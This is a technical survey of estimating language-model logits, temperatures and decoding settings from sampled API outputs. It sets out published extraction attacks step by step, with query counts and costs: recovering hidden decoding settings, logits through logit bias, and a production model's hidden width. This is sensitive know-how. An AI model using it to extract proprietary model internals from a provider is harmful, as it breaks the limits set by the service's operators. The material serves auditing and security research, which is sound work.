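Splitting the draws between T = 1 and T = 2 is a reasonable compromise, but putting them all at T = 1.7 does better for two of the three tokens and almost as well for the third. Pooling therefore doesn't remove the need to choose a good temperature. It is mainly useful because the caller rarely knows the best temperature in advance, and pooling lets the pilot draws used to find it count toward the final estimate.

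*Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) uses the same likelihood in reverse, to estimate the temperature from known logits and generated text. The best estimate is the temperature at which the sum of the chosen tokens' logits equals its expected value. A caller with a local copy of an open-weight model could use this to find out what temperature a host really applies. Without known logits, the caller can't tell if all the temperatures are off by the same factor. If every true temperature is 10% higher than its label, all the estimated gaps are about 9% too small, but the fit still looks perfect.

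### A similar method in physics

Physicists have long combined samples from several temperatures. In a simulation at inverse temperature β, the probability that the system has energy E is proportional to Ω(E)·exp(−βE), where Ω(E) is the number of states with that energy. A simulation at one temperature mostly visits a narrow range of energies. *Monte Carlo simulation of an strongly coupled XY model in three dimensions* credits Ferrenberg and Swendsen with an efficient way to combine the histograms from several temperatures, so that each contributes at the energies where it is most informative.

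*DL_MONTE* (2018), which describes a simulation program, calls this multiple histogram reweighting and explains that it can also predict results at temperatures that were not simulated. For a language model, this would mean fitting logits to draws at T = 1 and T = 2, then using them to calculate the distribution at T = 1.5. The closely related weighted histogram method can also be derived by maximum likelihood, as *Analyzing and biasing simulations with PLUMED* (2018) shows.

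The physics problem has different unknowns, though. In *Statistical mechanics of graph models and their implications for emergent spacetime manifolds* (2012), for example, the energies are known whole numbers, and the method estimates how many states have each energy. For a language model, each token is a single state and its logit corresponds to a negative energy, so the number of states is known but the energies are not. Software written for the physics problem would therefore need changes before it could estimate logits.

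### What theory says about replacing logit access

Estimating logits from samples is harder than simulating a sampler with access to all logits, which *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) points out is easy.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, designed an algorithm that learns an approximate copy of a language model by requesting logits for many prompts. It relies on the observation that, for real models, a large table of logits with prompts as rows and continuations as columns is close to a low-rank matrix, so a small number of rows nearly determine the rest. They then asked whether the algorithm would still work if the API returned only sampled tokens.

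It would, but possibly at an enormous cost. Suppose that no logit is more than λ away from the average logit across a vocabulary of V tokens. Every token then has a probability of at least exp(−2λ)/V. Golowich and colleagues conclude that the number of draws needed to estimate a prompt's logits to within ε, with a failure probability of at most δ, is at most a constant times

exp(2λ)·V·ln(V/δ)/ε²

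The cost is exponential in the range of the logits. Their next remark is that a free choice of temperature removes this exponential. At T = λ, every scaled logit is within 1 of the average, so exp(2λ) becomes exp(2), or about 7.4. The caller must multiply the estimates by λ to get back to the original scale, which means that they have to be λ times more precise. This adds a factor of λ², and the total becomes

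exp(2)·λ²·V·ln(V/δ)/ε²

This is polynomial in all the quantities involved, which counts as efficient in theoretical computer science. In the toy model with 100,000 tail tokens, λ is about 20. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, and ignoring the unspecified constant, the first formula gives 4 × 10²⁵ draws and the second gives 5 × 10¹¹, which is still far too many to be practical for a single prompt.

Part of the problem is that the proof uses a temperature chosen for convenience. In the toy model, measuring a tail token's gap of 20 to ±0.1 takes about 55 billion draws at T = 1, 53 million at T = 2 and 5.5 billion at T = 20 (the proof's choice). The same 53 million draws would measure the gaps of all 100,000 tail tokens equally precisely, which works out to about 530 draws per token. A good temperature therefore needs about 100 times fewer draws than the proof's, but the number of draws still grows with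 vocabulary size because each token has to appear several hundred times.

Any method that receives one token per query needs many queries to recover a full set of logits. Carlini and colleagues point out that a single token from a vocabulary of V tokens carries at most log₂ V bits of information, about 16.6 bits for V = 100,000. If each logit could be anywhere in a range of 20 nats, finding it to within 0.1 takes about 7.6 bits, so finding all 100,000 would take at least 46,000 queries. Sampling at T = 2 needs over 1,000 times as many, since most draws give very little information about any particular logit.

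Learning a whole model requires logits for many prompts, which again multiplies the number of samples needed. In the main theorem of Golowich and colleagues, the worst-case bound on the number of logit queries grows with the fourth power of the vocabulary size and the thirteenth power of the text length. A simplified version of the algorithm produced readable sentences when the researchers ran it on a very small model of children's stories. The theorem shows that text access with adjustable temperature is not fundamentally weaker than logit access, but it doesn't show that copying a large commercial model this way would be practical.

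It is still an open question whether an efficient learning algorithm exists for a sampler with no temperature setting. Golowich and colleagues explain why such an algorithm would be surprising. If a model's logits are very far apart, it outputs the same token almost every time, so the samples show which token has the highest logit but hardly anything about the margin. An algorithm that could learn from such samples could also efficiently learn certain yes-or-no functions from their answers alone, which appears to be an open problem in learning theory. At a high enough temperature, other tokens appear too, and the margin can be estimated from their counts.

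### Imitating a low temperature without a temperature setting

A caller who can't change the temperature can still imitate a lower one, which may be useful because temperatures near zero help detect changes in a model. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact method for doing this. It was developed for models that produce several tokens at once and have no explicit probabilities, but it works with any sampler that returns one of a finite set of outputs. The method can't imitate a higher temperature, so it doesn't help with rare tokens.

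A caller can imitate T = 0.5 with a sampler at T = 1 by taking two draws. If they match, the caller keeps that token; if they differ, the caller starts again. The chance that both draws are token i is p_i², and dividing by the total chance of a match gives exactly the distribution at T = 0.5. For T = 1/n, the caller needs n matching draws.

Temperatures between these values need a second stage. For T = 0.8, the exponent 1/T is 1.25, with a whole part of 1 and a fractional part of 0.25. The first stage is a single draw, which becomes the candidate. In the second stage, the caller keeps drawing and accepts the candidate if a draw matches it. After the i-th draw that does not match, the caller abandons the candidate with probability 0.25/i and starts again from the first stage. Shao and colleagues prove that this accepts a candidate with probability p^0.25, which is the correction needed.

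The number of draws needed per output depends heavily on the distribution. In the four-token model, each output takes an average of 3.2 draws at T = 0.8, 2.6 at T = 0.5 and 38 at T = 0.1. On a border input with two equally likely tokens, each output at T = 0.1 takes 5,120 draws on average, because ten draws rarely all match. Temperatures just below 1 can also take many draws when the vocabulary is large, since the second stage may have to continue until a rare candidate appears again.

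For low temperatures, the researchers also give an approximation that needs fewer draws because it reuses one batch. To imitate T = 0.5, the caller counts the pairs of draws in the batch that produced the same token. If token A appears three times and token B twice, there are three pairs of A and one pair of B, so the caller outputs A with probability 3/4 and B with 1/4. The result is slightly biased for any finite batch, but the bias approaches zero as the batch grows.

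## Checking for distortions in the counts

The estimates so far depend on the service drawing every token independently from one softmax distribution at the requested temperature. If it doesn't, the estimates are biased, and drawing more samples reduces their variance but not the bias. A caller can detect most of these faults from the counts and correct for some of them.

### A straight-line test

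For a plain softmax, the log ratio of two tokens' counts, ln(n_i/n_j), is about (z_i − z_j)/T. Plotting it against 1/T should therefore give a straight line through the origin whose slope is the difference between the two logits. For some invented faults, the table shows the expected log ratio of "blue" to "clear" in the four-token toy model, where their logits differ by 2.

| What the service does | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 |
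|---|---|---|---|
| Samples correctly | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Displays two equally likely tokens as "blue" | 1.69 | 2.69 | 4.69 |
| Swaps 10% of tokens for "blue" or "clear" at random | 0.88 | 1.68 | 2.65 |
| Never samples above T = 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Uses temperatures 10% higher than requested | 0.91 | 1.82 | 3.64 |

Merging two tokens doubles the count of "blue" at every temperature, which moves the line up by ln 2. A bias that the service adds after dividing by the temperature also shifts the line, while a bias added before the division changes only the slope. Random swaps keep "clear" from becoming rare, so the line flattens at low temperatures. The distortion in the last row still produces a straight line through the origin, so this test can't detect it.

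To distinguish a bend from noise, the caller can fit the best line through the origin, weighting each point by the inverse of its variance, 1/n_i + 1/n_j. The test statistic is the sum of the squared residuals, each divided by its variance. With three temperatures, this statistic exceeds 6 by chance 5% of the time. With 1,000 draws at each temperature, it would be about 15 for the service that swaps tokens. If the caller also fits an intercept, the intercept's standard error is about 0.13, so a shift of ln 2 (0.69) would be obvious.

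### Missing tokens

The straight-line test does not detect truncation, because truncation rescales the probabilities of all surviving tokens by the same factor and leaves their ratios unchanged. Missing tokens reveal it instead. If the fitted logits predict at least three appearances of a token, the probability that it never appears without truncation is at most 5%.

A token that the service removes at every temperature leaves no counts to fit. As draws accumulate, the number of different tokens observed stops growing, and the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen probability falls to zero. That estimate is correct for the service's output but too low for the model, which still gives the missing tokens some probability. The caller can conclude only that a missing token's gap is at least as large as that of the rarest token returned.

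Services usually apply the temperature before truncating. Reversing the order makes no difference for top-k, because temperature doesn't change which tokens are most likely, but it does for top-p. With p = 0.95 and T = 0.5 in the toy model, the usual order keeps only "blue", while truncating first keeps both "blue" and "clear". A thousand draws would show which order a service uses, because "clear" would appear about 18 times if the service truncates first and never if it uses the usual order.

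### Recovering hidden decoding settings

In 2023, two research groups showed how to work out a service's decoding settings from its outputs. Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, assumed that the attacker knows the model's own probabilities for at least the top two tokens, for example from logprobs or an open copy of the model. Their method has six stages:

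1. Send one prompt repeatedly and compare long outputs. If they never differ, the service uses either greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, or beam search, which tracks several candidate sequences and returns the most likely one.
2. Extend the output one token at a time. Greedy decoding never revises earlier tokens, but beam search sometimes does. The lowest-ranked token that ever appears at a position gives an estimate of how many candidates the search tracks.
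3. If the outputs do differ, estimate the temperature.
4. Count the different next tokens after several prompts. If the number is the same each time, the service probably uses top-k, and that number is k.
5. Otherwise, apply the estimated temperature to the model's probabilities and divide one token's result by its sampled probability. This gives the total probability of the surviving tokens, which is close to p if the service uses top-p.
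6. Repeat the division for other prompts. If the result varies, the service applies top-k before top-p, and the attacker searches for the value of k that fits two prompts at once.

The formula for the temperature is

T = ln(p_i/p_j) / ln(p′_i/p′_j)

where p is the model's own probability at T = 1 and p′ is the sampled one. The numerator is the difference between the two logits, and the denominator is the same difference divided by T. Naseh and colleagues prove this for temperature alone, then for temperature combined with top-p, with top-k, and with both. Truncation divides both sampled probabilities by the same sum, which cancels. Their proofs apply the temperature first, but the cancellation works in either order.

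The researchers tested the method on GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-Neo, using decoding settings they had chosen themselves. A thousand queries were too few to estimate the temperature well, but 10,000 were enough. For GPT-2, the estimates had a spread of 0.014 to 0.018 and averaged 0.002 to 0.010 too high. That spread is about as small as one could expect, since 10,000 draws of "blue" and "clear" at T = 1 would give the temperature to within ±0.016.

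Finding k took 700 queries when k was 30 and 8,000 when it was 100. At a temperature of 0.8, finding a k of 100 took 20,000 queries, because the lower temperature makes the least likely of the 100 tokens appear less often. When the service used both top-k and top-p, the estimates of k were up to 5 too low and those of p up to 0.033 too high. In a final test on 100 simulated APIs with random settings, Naseh and colleagues identified the right combination of methods every time. They estimated a worst case of 400,000 queries of five tokens each, which would have cost between $0.80 and $40 depending on the GPT-3 model.

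The fifth stage can estimate p inaccurately when a few tokens dominate. In the toy model with p = 0.95 and T = 1, the surviving tokens have a total probability of 0.994, so the estimate of p would be 0.994. That value reproduces the distribution for this prompt but could keep far too many tokens for another prompt. Prompts with many similarly likely next tokens give a better estimate.

In *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023), Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues used prompts whose output distribution they could roughly predict. To find k, they asked for random nouns and random adverbs. They kept drawing until both prompts had produced the same number of different words and every word had appeared at least twice, up to a limit of 3,200 draws per prompt. They tested four open models, each with 100 values of k between 1 and 500. The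 average error was only 0.9 to 2.3, but the share of exact answers ranged from 0% to 44%.

To estimate p, the researchers had the model complete "She came to visit in the month of" and "The accident occurred on March" 3,000 times each. For each prompt, they counted the number of different answers, l, and added up the l largest probabilities that a reference model gave for the same prompt. They then averaged the two sums. Accuracy depended heavily on the reference model. With GPT-2 Base as the reference, 93% of the estimates for GPT-2 Base were within 0.05 of the true p, compared with 77–88% for three other open models and 23% for GPT-3 Davinci. With Davinci as the reference, the share was 51% for Davinci and 7–8% for the open models.

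Ippolito and colleagues also tested ChatGPT for truncation in the winter of 2022–23. When they repeatedly asked it to roll a 20-sided die, it returned only 14 of the 20 numbers. Their four estimates of p ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 and averaged 0.81, but they had no way to check them. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) later reported that models asked to sample uniformly failed at every temperature, top-p and top-k setting tried. The six numbers could therefore be missing because the model gave them very low probabilities, rather than because truncation removed them.

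Newer tests usually check whether a service matches a known configuration instead of estimating each setting. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, take one response per prompt from the API and 100 from a local copy of the model. They score each response by how highly the local model ranks its tokens, then find where the API's score falls among the local ones. If the two systems match, these positions are uniformly distributed over many prompts. The paper includes a case study on mismatched decoding settings. The test is more practical than the 2023 methods, but it works only for models whose weights are public.

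### Why a reference is necessary

Counts from a single unknown temperature give an estimate only of Δ/T. If "blue" appears e² times as often as "clear", the logit gap Δ could be 2 at T = 1, 1 at T = 0.5 or 4 at T = 2. All three give the same probabilities, so no number of draws can distinguish them. Counting every token in the vocabulary doesn't help, because multiplying the temperature and all the logits by the same number leaves every probability unchanged.

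Logprobs for two tokens are enough to separate Δ from T. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* notes that OpenAI's API and vLLM, a program for running open models, typically compute logprobs at T = 1 whatever the sampling temperature. The difference between the two logprobs is then Δ, and dividing it by the log ratio of the tokens' counts gives T. Without logprobs or a local copy of the model, the caller can still use Δ/T to predict the service's behaviour at its current setting.

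### Answers that follow hidden reasoning

When a model reasons before answering, the answer's probability is an average over many reasoning passages. Suppose the model follows one of two paths, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and that the answer is then A with probability 0.99 on the first path and 0.01 on the second. At T = 1, the overall probability of A is

0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696

If the service lowers the temperature to 0.5 for the answer token only, each path's answer becomes nearly certain, and the probability of A becomes 0.70. A single softmax with a probability of 0.696 for A at T = 1 would instead give 0.696²/(0.696² + 0.304²) = 0.84.

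The log ratio of A to the other answer is 0.68 at T = 2, 0.83 at T = 1 and 0.85 at T = 0.5, so the plot is almost flat. As the temperature falls, the log ratio approaches ln(0.7/0.3), which depends only on how often the model takes each path. The model is nearly certain of its answer on either path, but a caller who treated these counts as draws from a single softmax would conclude that it was undecided. With 500 draws at each of T = 1 and T = 0.5, the result would be about 3.7 standard errors from what a single softmax predicts.

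The test can also miss a mixture. If the temperature applied to the reasoning too, and a single token decided the path, the first path's probability would rise to 0.845 at T = 0.5. The probability of A would also be 0.845, close to the softmax prediction of 0.84. Real reasoning passages contain many tokens, so the effect of temperature on them is hard to predict.

Answer counts alone aren't enough to determine the logits on each reasoning path. Turning reasoning off removes the problem, but some models don't allow this. Claude Opus 5.5 is one, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

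### Numerical noise, updates and routing

At T = 0, the same prompt should always give the same token, but sometimes it doesn't. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, explain that computers round each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. The order depends partly on how many other requests the server is processing. In models that send each token through a few of many "expert" subnetworks, small differences can also change which experts the model uses. The researchers sent thousands of requests with fixed random seeds to OpenAI's API and found that outputs diverged at only a few token positions.

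Border inputs are the most sensitive to this noise. Suppose two tokens have a gap of 0.01, and rounding adds noise to the gap with a standard deviation of 0.01. At T = 0, the top token would be chosen only 84% of the time. The caller might then wrongly infer that the temperature was above zero, or that the gap was much larger. At T = 1, the same noise would typically change a token's probability by at most 0.0025, well below the standard error of up to 0.016 for 1,000 draws, so rounding hardly affects ordinary sampling. Zhu and colleagues found that their test flagged a difference between the same model on two types of GPU in only 6–9% of trials, close to the 5% expected by chance.

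A model update during collection is a bigger problem. If the caller takes all the T = 1 draws on Monday and all the T = 2 draws on Tuesday, an update between them can look like a bend in the line. Alternating between temperatures avoids this. The caller can then split the draws into B batches of m and calculate

χ² = Σ_b (c_b − m·p̂)² / (m·p̂(1−p̂))

where c_b is the token's count in batch b and p̂ is its overall share. If nothing changed, this should be around B − 1. For 20 batches of 100, a value above 30 has a 5% chance of occurring without a change. If the token's probability rose from 0.5 to 0.6 halfway through, the expected value would be about 39. The caller can then discard the draws from one side of the change, or analyse the two sides separately. (Tests designed to detect model changes are more sensitive.)

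Random routing is harder to detect because the batches vary no more than usual when the service chooses a model independently for each request. Zhu and colleagues describe the output distribution as (1−q) times the first model's plus q times the second's, where q is the share of requests sent to the second model. The straight-line test may still show a bend, as with hidden reasoning. Ippolito and colleagues point out that output from several servers running different models, each using greedy decoding, could look like top-k sampling.

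### Draws that are not independent

Some services might cache a response and return it when the same prompt arrives again. If 1,000 requests return only 50 fresh draws, each 20 times, the standard error for "blue" is 0.047, not 0.010. One-token answers repeat naturally, so the caller should test for caching with a long, open-ended continuation, where exact duplicates should be very rare. Adding a random word to each prompt may avoid the cache, but it also changes the distribution being measured.

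A reused random seed has a similar effect, because the seed determines which token the sampler picks from a given distribution. Even using the same list of seeds at each temperature correlates the errors across temperatures, so the standard errors in the straight-line test would be wrong. Using a new seed for every draw, or leaving the seed unset, avoids both problems.

Watermarks can make draws dependent too. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which leaves a hidden statistical pattern in generated text. It computes a seed from the last four tokens and a secret key, then uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a series of random scores of 0 or 1. After applying any temperature and truncation, the sampler draws many candidate tokens and pairs them off in a knockout tournament. In each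 round, the token with the higher score wins, and ties are broken at random.

This leaves the probabilities unchanged on average over seeds, but someone who repeats one prompt may get the same seed every time. If a token has probability p and score g, a single round changes its probability to

p·(1 + g − G)

where G is the total probability of the tokens with a score of 1. If only "clear" scores 1, its probability at T = 1 rises from 0.118 to 0.223.

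Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds, which makes the effect much stronger. For two tokens with probabilities p and 1−p, let v = p(1−p). Each round reduces v by v²/2 on average. If the two tokens start out equally likely, the average v after 30 rounds is at most 0.053, so two draws with the same seed would differ at most 11% of the time instead of 50%. The caller could mistake this for a very low temperature, and the token that keeps appearing may not be the model's most likely one.

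How much this matters depends on how the service handles repeated contexts. SynthID-Text can keep a record of the four-token sequences it has already seen and skip the watermark when one repeats. Dathathri and colleagues kept this record only within a single response in most of their experiments, so separate requests could still share a seed. A record covering many responses would largely solve the problem.

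Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text for its Claude models, in which the key and a few preceding words determine the choice of the next word. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that on some older models the watermark may be unreliable when the caller changes the temperature, top-p or top-k from the default. The watermark may therefore depend on the temperature, and draws at the default temperature could be dependent while the others are not, which would distort the straight-line plot. One partial remedy is to have the model write a different short phrase before each answer so that the seeds vary, but the result is then an average over those phrases.

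### Hidden prompts and ambiguous text

Many services add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user doesn't see. If it never changes, the counts still give valid estimates, but for the model with those instructions. A system prompt that includes the date could change the distribution from one day to the next.

The effect of a hidden prompt varies widely. Naseh and colleagues found that adding a prompt before a long text of the same kind barely changed the next-token probabilities, so an attacker could still use the base model as a reference. Zhu and colleagues easily detected hidden prompts that tell a model to ignore its safety rules. Their test caught 86–90% of cases, averaged over every possible share of affected requests. A hidden prompt has more influence when the question is short, so a caller comparing a service with a local model should include some long prompts.

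The same visible text can also come from different token sequences. A model might write "blue" as one token or as "bl" followed by "ue", and many vocabularies have separate tokens for the word with and without a leading space. If the caller counts only the text, the count combines the probabilities of all these versions. Two versions with equal logits shift the line by ln 2, as in the table above. If their logits differ, the line bends, because the less likely version makes up a larger share of the count at higher temperatures.

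Formatting can also cause false alarms. In an audit by Zhu and colleagues, one API left out the space at the start of each response, and a test that compared characters flagged it in every trial. After they restored the space, the test flagged it in 21% of trials. A caller should save the raw text and use token IDs where the API returns them.

### A validation run on a local model

Before paying for draws from a hosted model, the caller can test the whole procedure on an open-weight model, where the true logits are available. A good set of prompts would include one with an obvious answer, one borderline case and one open-ended question. For each prompt, the caller saves the full logits, turns off top-k and top-p, and collects draws at three or more temperatures with the same code that will later query the hosted model.

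The true probabilities have to be computed at the same temperature as the samples. Logprobs from vLLM are typically for T = 1, so the caller should divide them by the sampling temperature and apply the softmax again before comparing them with the counts. This requires logprobs for the whole vocabulary. With only the top 20, the caller can compare the ratios between those tokens' probabilities but not the absolute probabilities.

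If everything works, about 95% of the 95% intervals should contain the true gaps. Of 60 intervals, about three should miss the true gap, and ten misses would suggest a bug. The straight-line and batch tests should each raise a false alarm about 5% of the time.

The caller should then introduce faults on purpose by turning on top-p, reusing seeds, mixing the outputs of two prompts, or returning each response twice. This shows which faults the tests can detect with the planned number of draws. For example, returning each response twice within a batch doubles the variance of the counts, so the expected χ² for 20 batches rises from 19 to 38. That is above the threshold of 30, but a single run could still fall below it, so a caller worried about caching should collect more batches.

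## How sampling compares with log probabilities and logit bias

Plain sampling usually takes more requests than any other way of learning a model's logits. If an API reports logprobs, a caller can read some logit gaps from a single response. If it accepts a logit bias, a caller can find any gap in a few requests. Sampling is the best method only when an API offers neither. Common tokens need relatively few draws, but measuring a whole vocabulary takes tens of millions of draws per prompt.

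### Logit bias with logprobs

In the four-token toy model, "seven" has a logit gap of 10, so an API that reports only the two most likely tokens would normally leave it out. A bias of 12 raises its logit from 2 to 14, above the 12 of "blue". The API then reports logprobs of −0.144 for "seven" and −2.144 for "blue". "Seven" is now 2 nats ahead after a boost of 12, so its original gap was 10. In general

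Δ_i = B + y_top − y_i

where B is the bias and the y values are the reported logprobs. One request gives an almost exact answer. Sampling needs at least 42,000 draws to measure the same gap to ±0.1.

Carlini and colleagues call the top token in this method the reference token. If the API reports five logprobs per request, one belongs to the reference token and the other four are new, so covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 requests.

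Finlayson, in *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*, shows that the caller can also manage without a reference. A bias of B multiplies a token's odds by e^B, so if its biased probability is p′, the original probability is

p = p′ / (p′ + e^B·(1 − p′))

For "seven", p′ is 0.866 and the formula gives 0.00004, which is correct. A version that handles several tokens at once uses all five reported logprobs and should reduce the total to 20,000 requests. In practice it does worse, because a large bias pushes the biased tokens' combined probability so close to 1 that rounding destroys the small remainder the formula depends on. Carlini and colleagues' five-logprob method had the same problem. It needed more requests than the reference-token method and gave half as many bits of precision.

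The same request does not always return the same logprobs. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, saw this on OpenAI's API and modelled it as a random choice among a few fixed sets of outputs. They leave the two most likely tokens unbiased in every request and use the difference between those tokens' logprobs to identify which set a response came from. They estimate that having four sets raises the number of requests per prompt from 25,000 to 133,000.

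Even one reported logprob is enough to estimate another token's probability using logit bias. Carlini and colleagues lower a token's logit by 1 and measure how much the top token's probability rises. In the toy model, lowering the logit of "clear" raises the probability of "blue" from 0.876 to 0.946, which implies that "clear" had a probability of 0.118. The same change to "seven" would raise the probability of "blue" by only about 0.00002, so this method is much less precise for rare tokens.

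### Logit bias without logprobs

After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the logprobs it reports, which blocks all of these methods. But a bias still changes which token the model outputs, and *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that this is enough to recover the logits. At T = 0, the model outputs a token as soon as the token's bias exceeds the gap between its logit and the highest logit, so the caller only has to find that threshold.

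Suppose the caller knows the gap for "seven" is between 0 and 30. A bias of 15 produces "seven" and a bias of 7.5 produces "blue", so the gap is between 7.5 and 15. Each request halves the interval, and after eight requests the caller knows the gap is between 9.96 and 10.08.

If the API doesn't allow T = 0, logit bias still greatly reduces the number of draws needed. A bias of 10 on "seven" makes it about as likely as "blue", and measuring the remaining logit difference to ±0.1 at T = 1 then takes about 430 draws, compared with 2.5 million without the bias.

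Carlini and colleagues bias many tokens at once, because searching for one token's logit at a time wastes most of the information in each response. OpenAI's API accepted biases on up to 300 tokens. If the model returns token A, then A's biased logit must be at least as high as every other token's, so one response gives hundreds of inequalities. The caller combines these to narrow the range of possible values for each logit. The method works best when the biases give each token a similar chance of being returned, because the result is hardest to predict and therefore most informative.

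Carlini and colleagues measured the precision of each method as the average number of bits on which the recovered and true logits agree.

| What the caller has | Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 logprobs and logit bias | Reference token | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Top-5 logprobs and logit bias | All five logprobs | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| One logprob and logit bias | Lower one token by 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
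| Logit bias alone | One token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Logit bias alone | Many tokens at once | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Logit bias alone | Many tokens, balanced chances | 18.0 | 3.7 |

Without logprobs, the best attack needed about 15 times as many queries, but it still recovered the logits very precisely. The researchers also calculated that, if the logits are spread evenly over the allowed range, any method using logit bias alone needs at least about half as many queries as their best one.

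### What the same logits cost by sampling

For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 3.7 queries per logit comes to 370,000 queries. The gap error formula gives the equivalent cost of sampling. At T = 20, a model's tokens are almost equally likely, so each has a probability of about 1 in 100,000. Measuring every gap to ±0.1 then takes

20² × (100,000 + 100,000) / 0.1² = 8 billion draws

This is about 22,000 times as many as the logit-bias method needs. Common APIs don't allow T = 20 anyway. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current ones stop at T = 2.

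The limit isn't a problem for the caller, since sampling at T = 2 takes only 53 million draws in the toy model with 100,000 tail tokens. If the logits instead follow the logarithmic curve that fits real models, with a slope of 1.6, measuring the least likely token takes about 180 million draws.

| Method | Cost for one prompt | Error in each gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-5 logprobs and logit bias | 25,000 queries | about 0.0000001 |
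| Logit bias alone | 370,000 queries | about 0.000004 |
| Sampling at T = 2, toy tail | 53 million draws | 0.1 |
| Sampling at T = 2, logarithmic curve | 180 million draws | 0.1 or less |
| Sampling at T = 20, equally likely tokens | 8 billion draws | 0.1 |

(The first two errors assume that b bits of precision mean an error of about 2^−b, as in Carlini and colleagues' theoretical analysis.)

Parallel completions narrow the gap in the number of requests. With 128 completions per request, 53 million draws take about 414,000 requests, close to the figure for logit bias alone. The caller still pays for 53 million output tokens, and the result is much less precise. Each extra bit of precision requires four times as many draws, while a binary search needs one more query per token. Matching 18 bits by sampling would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ draws, even with the toy tail.

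Many callers don't need this precision or probabilities for the whole vocabulary. An error of 0.1 nats changes a ratio of probabilities by only about 10%. Measuring the gap for "clear" to that precision takes about 960 draws at T = 1, which costs little for a short prompt and a one-token answer. Sampling is therefore a reasonable substitute for studying a model's ratings or its choice between a few likely words, but a poor one for measuring the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

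Morris and colleagues recovered next-token distributions from a local copy of Llama-2 by binary search and by sampling, then tested how well each could be used to reconstruct a hidden prompt. Binary search produced useful distributions in fewer queries. The researchers attribute this to information in the probabilities of very unlikely words, which sampling almost never produces.

### Finding a model's hidden width

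Precise logits for many prompts can reveal part of a model's architecture. A model computes its logits from a vector h that is much shorter than the vocabulary. The length of h is the model's hidden width, d, which is often related to its total number of parameters.

If d is 2, the logits for every prompt are a weighted sum of the same two patterns, however many tokens are in the vocabulary. Once the caller has the logits for two sufficiently different prompts, the logits for any third prompt are a weighted sum of those two sets. For a real model, a table of logits with one row per prompt has rank at most d, meaning that at most d of its rows are independent.

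The caller can find d from the table's singular values, which measure the strength of each independent pattern. If the table has more than d prompts and more than d tokens, d of its singular values should be substantial, and the rest should drop sharply to tiny values caused by rounding. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models and found the width to within 1 for five of them. Slightly more than 2,048 prompts were enough for Pythia-1.4B, which has a width of 2,048.

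"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" used the reference-token method to collect logits from OpenAI's models. It found that ada has a width of 1,024 and babbage a width of 2,048, at a cost of $1 and $2. Recovering the whole final layer of both models cost $16, although this method can determine the layer only up to an unknown linear transformation. The paper also found the widths of two GPT-3.5 models for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed those widths but asked the researchers not to publish them.

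Finlayson and colleagues independently estimated the width of a GPT-3.5 model from nearly 6,000 sets of outputs. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and corrupted outputs can only make the estimate too high. About 500 corrupted outputs would explain the difference.

The low rank also reduces the number of requests needed for further extraction. After collecting d complete sets of outputs, a caller can measure about d tokens for a new prompt and calculate the rest. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this takes 800 requests instead of 20,000 for a model with a width of 4,096. With sampling, errors in the measured tokens would carry over into all the calculated ones.

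### Why sampling noise hides the width

Sampling errors are nearly independent from one token to the next and don't follow the model's d patterns, so a table of estimated logits has full rank even if the true table doesn't.

For a table of n prompts and m tokens with independent errors of standard deviation σ, the largest singular value of the noise is about

σ·(√n + √m)

With 5,000 prompts, 5,000 tokens and an error of 0.1, the largest singular value of the noise is about 14, so the noise hides any pattern whose singular value is well below that. If a model with a width of 4,096 used all its patterns equally, and its logits had a standard deviation of 1.9, each pattern's singular value would be about 150, and the drop after the 4,096th singular value would still be visible.

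Real models use some patterns much less than others. Carlini and colleagues' method was clearly wrong on only one model, GPT-2 Small, where it gave a hidden dimension of 757 instead of 768. Rounding hid the smallest dozen or so singular values until the researchers ran the model at higher precision, and sampling noise would hide many more.

Under the logarithmic curve with a slope of 1.6, measuring the 5,000 most likely tokens with an error of even 0.1 takes about 17 million draws per prompt, or 83 billion for 5,000 prompts. This is an underestimate because the most likely tokens differ between prompts, while the table needs the same tokens in every row.

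Rounding the model's weights does not have the same effect as sampling noise. Carlini and colleagues reduced the weights of Llama-7B to 8 and then 4 bits and recovered the same width with the same number of queries. A model with rounded weights still computes its logits from a vector of length d, so the low rank remains, whereas sampling noise enters after the logits are computed.

### Could temperature and top-k replace logit bias?

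Carlini and colleagues remark that unrestricted temperature and top-k settings could also leak logits. This is plausible because top-k removes the tail tokens that waste draws at high temperatures. In the toy model with 100,000 tail tokens, setting k to 4 reduces the number of draws needed for "seven" at T = 4 from 14 million to 42,000.

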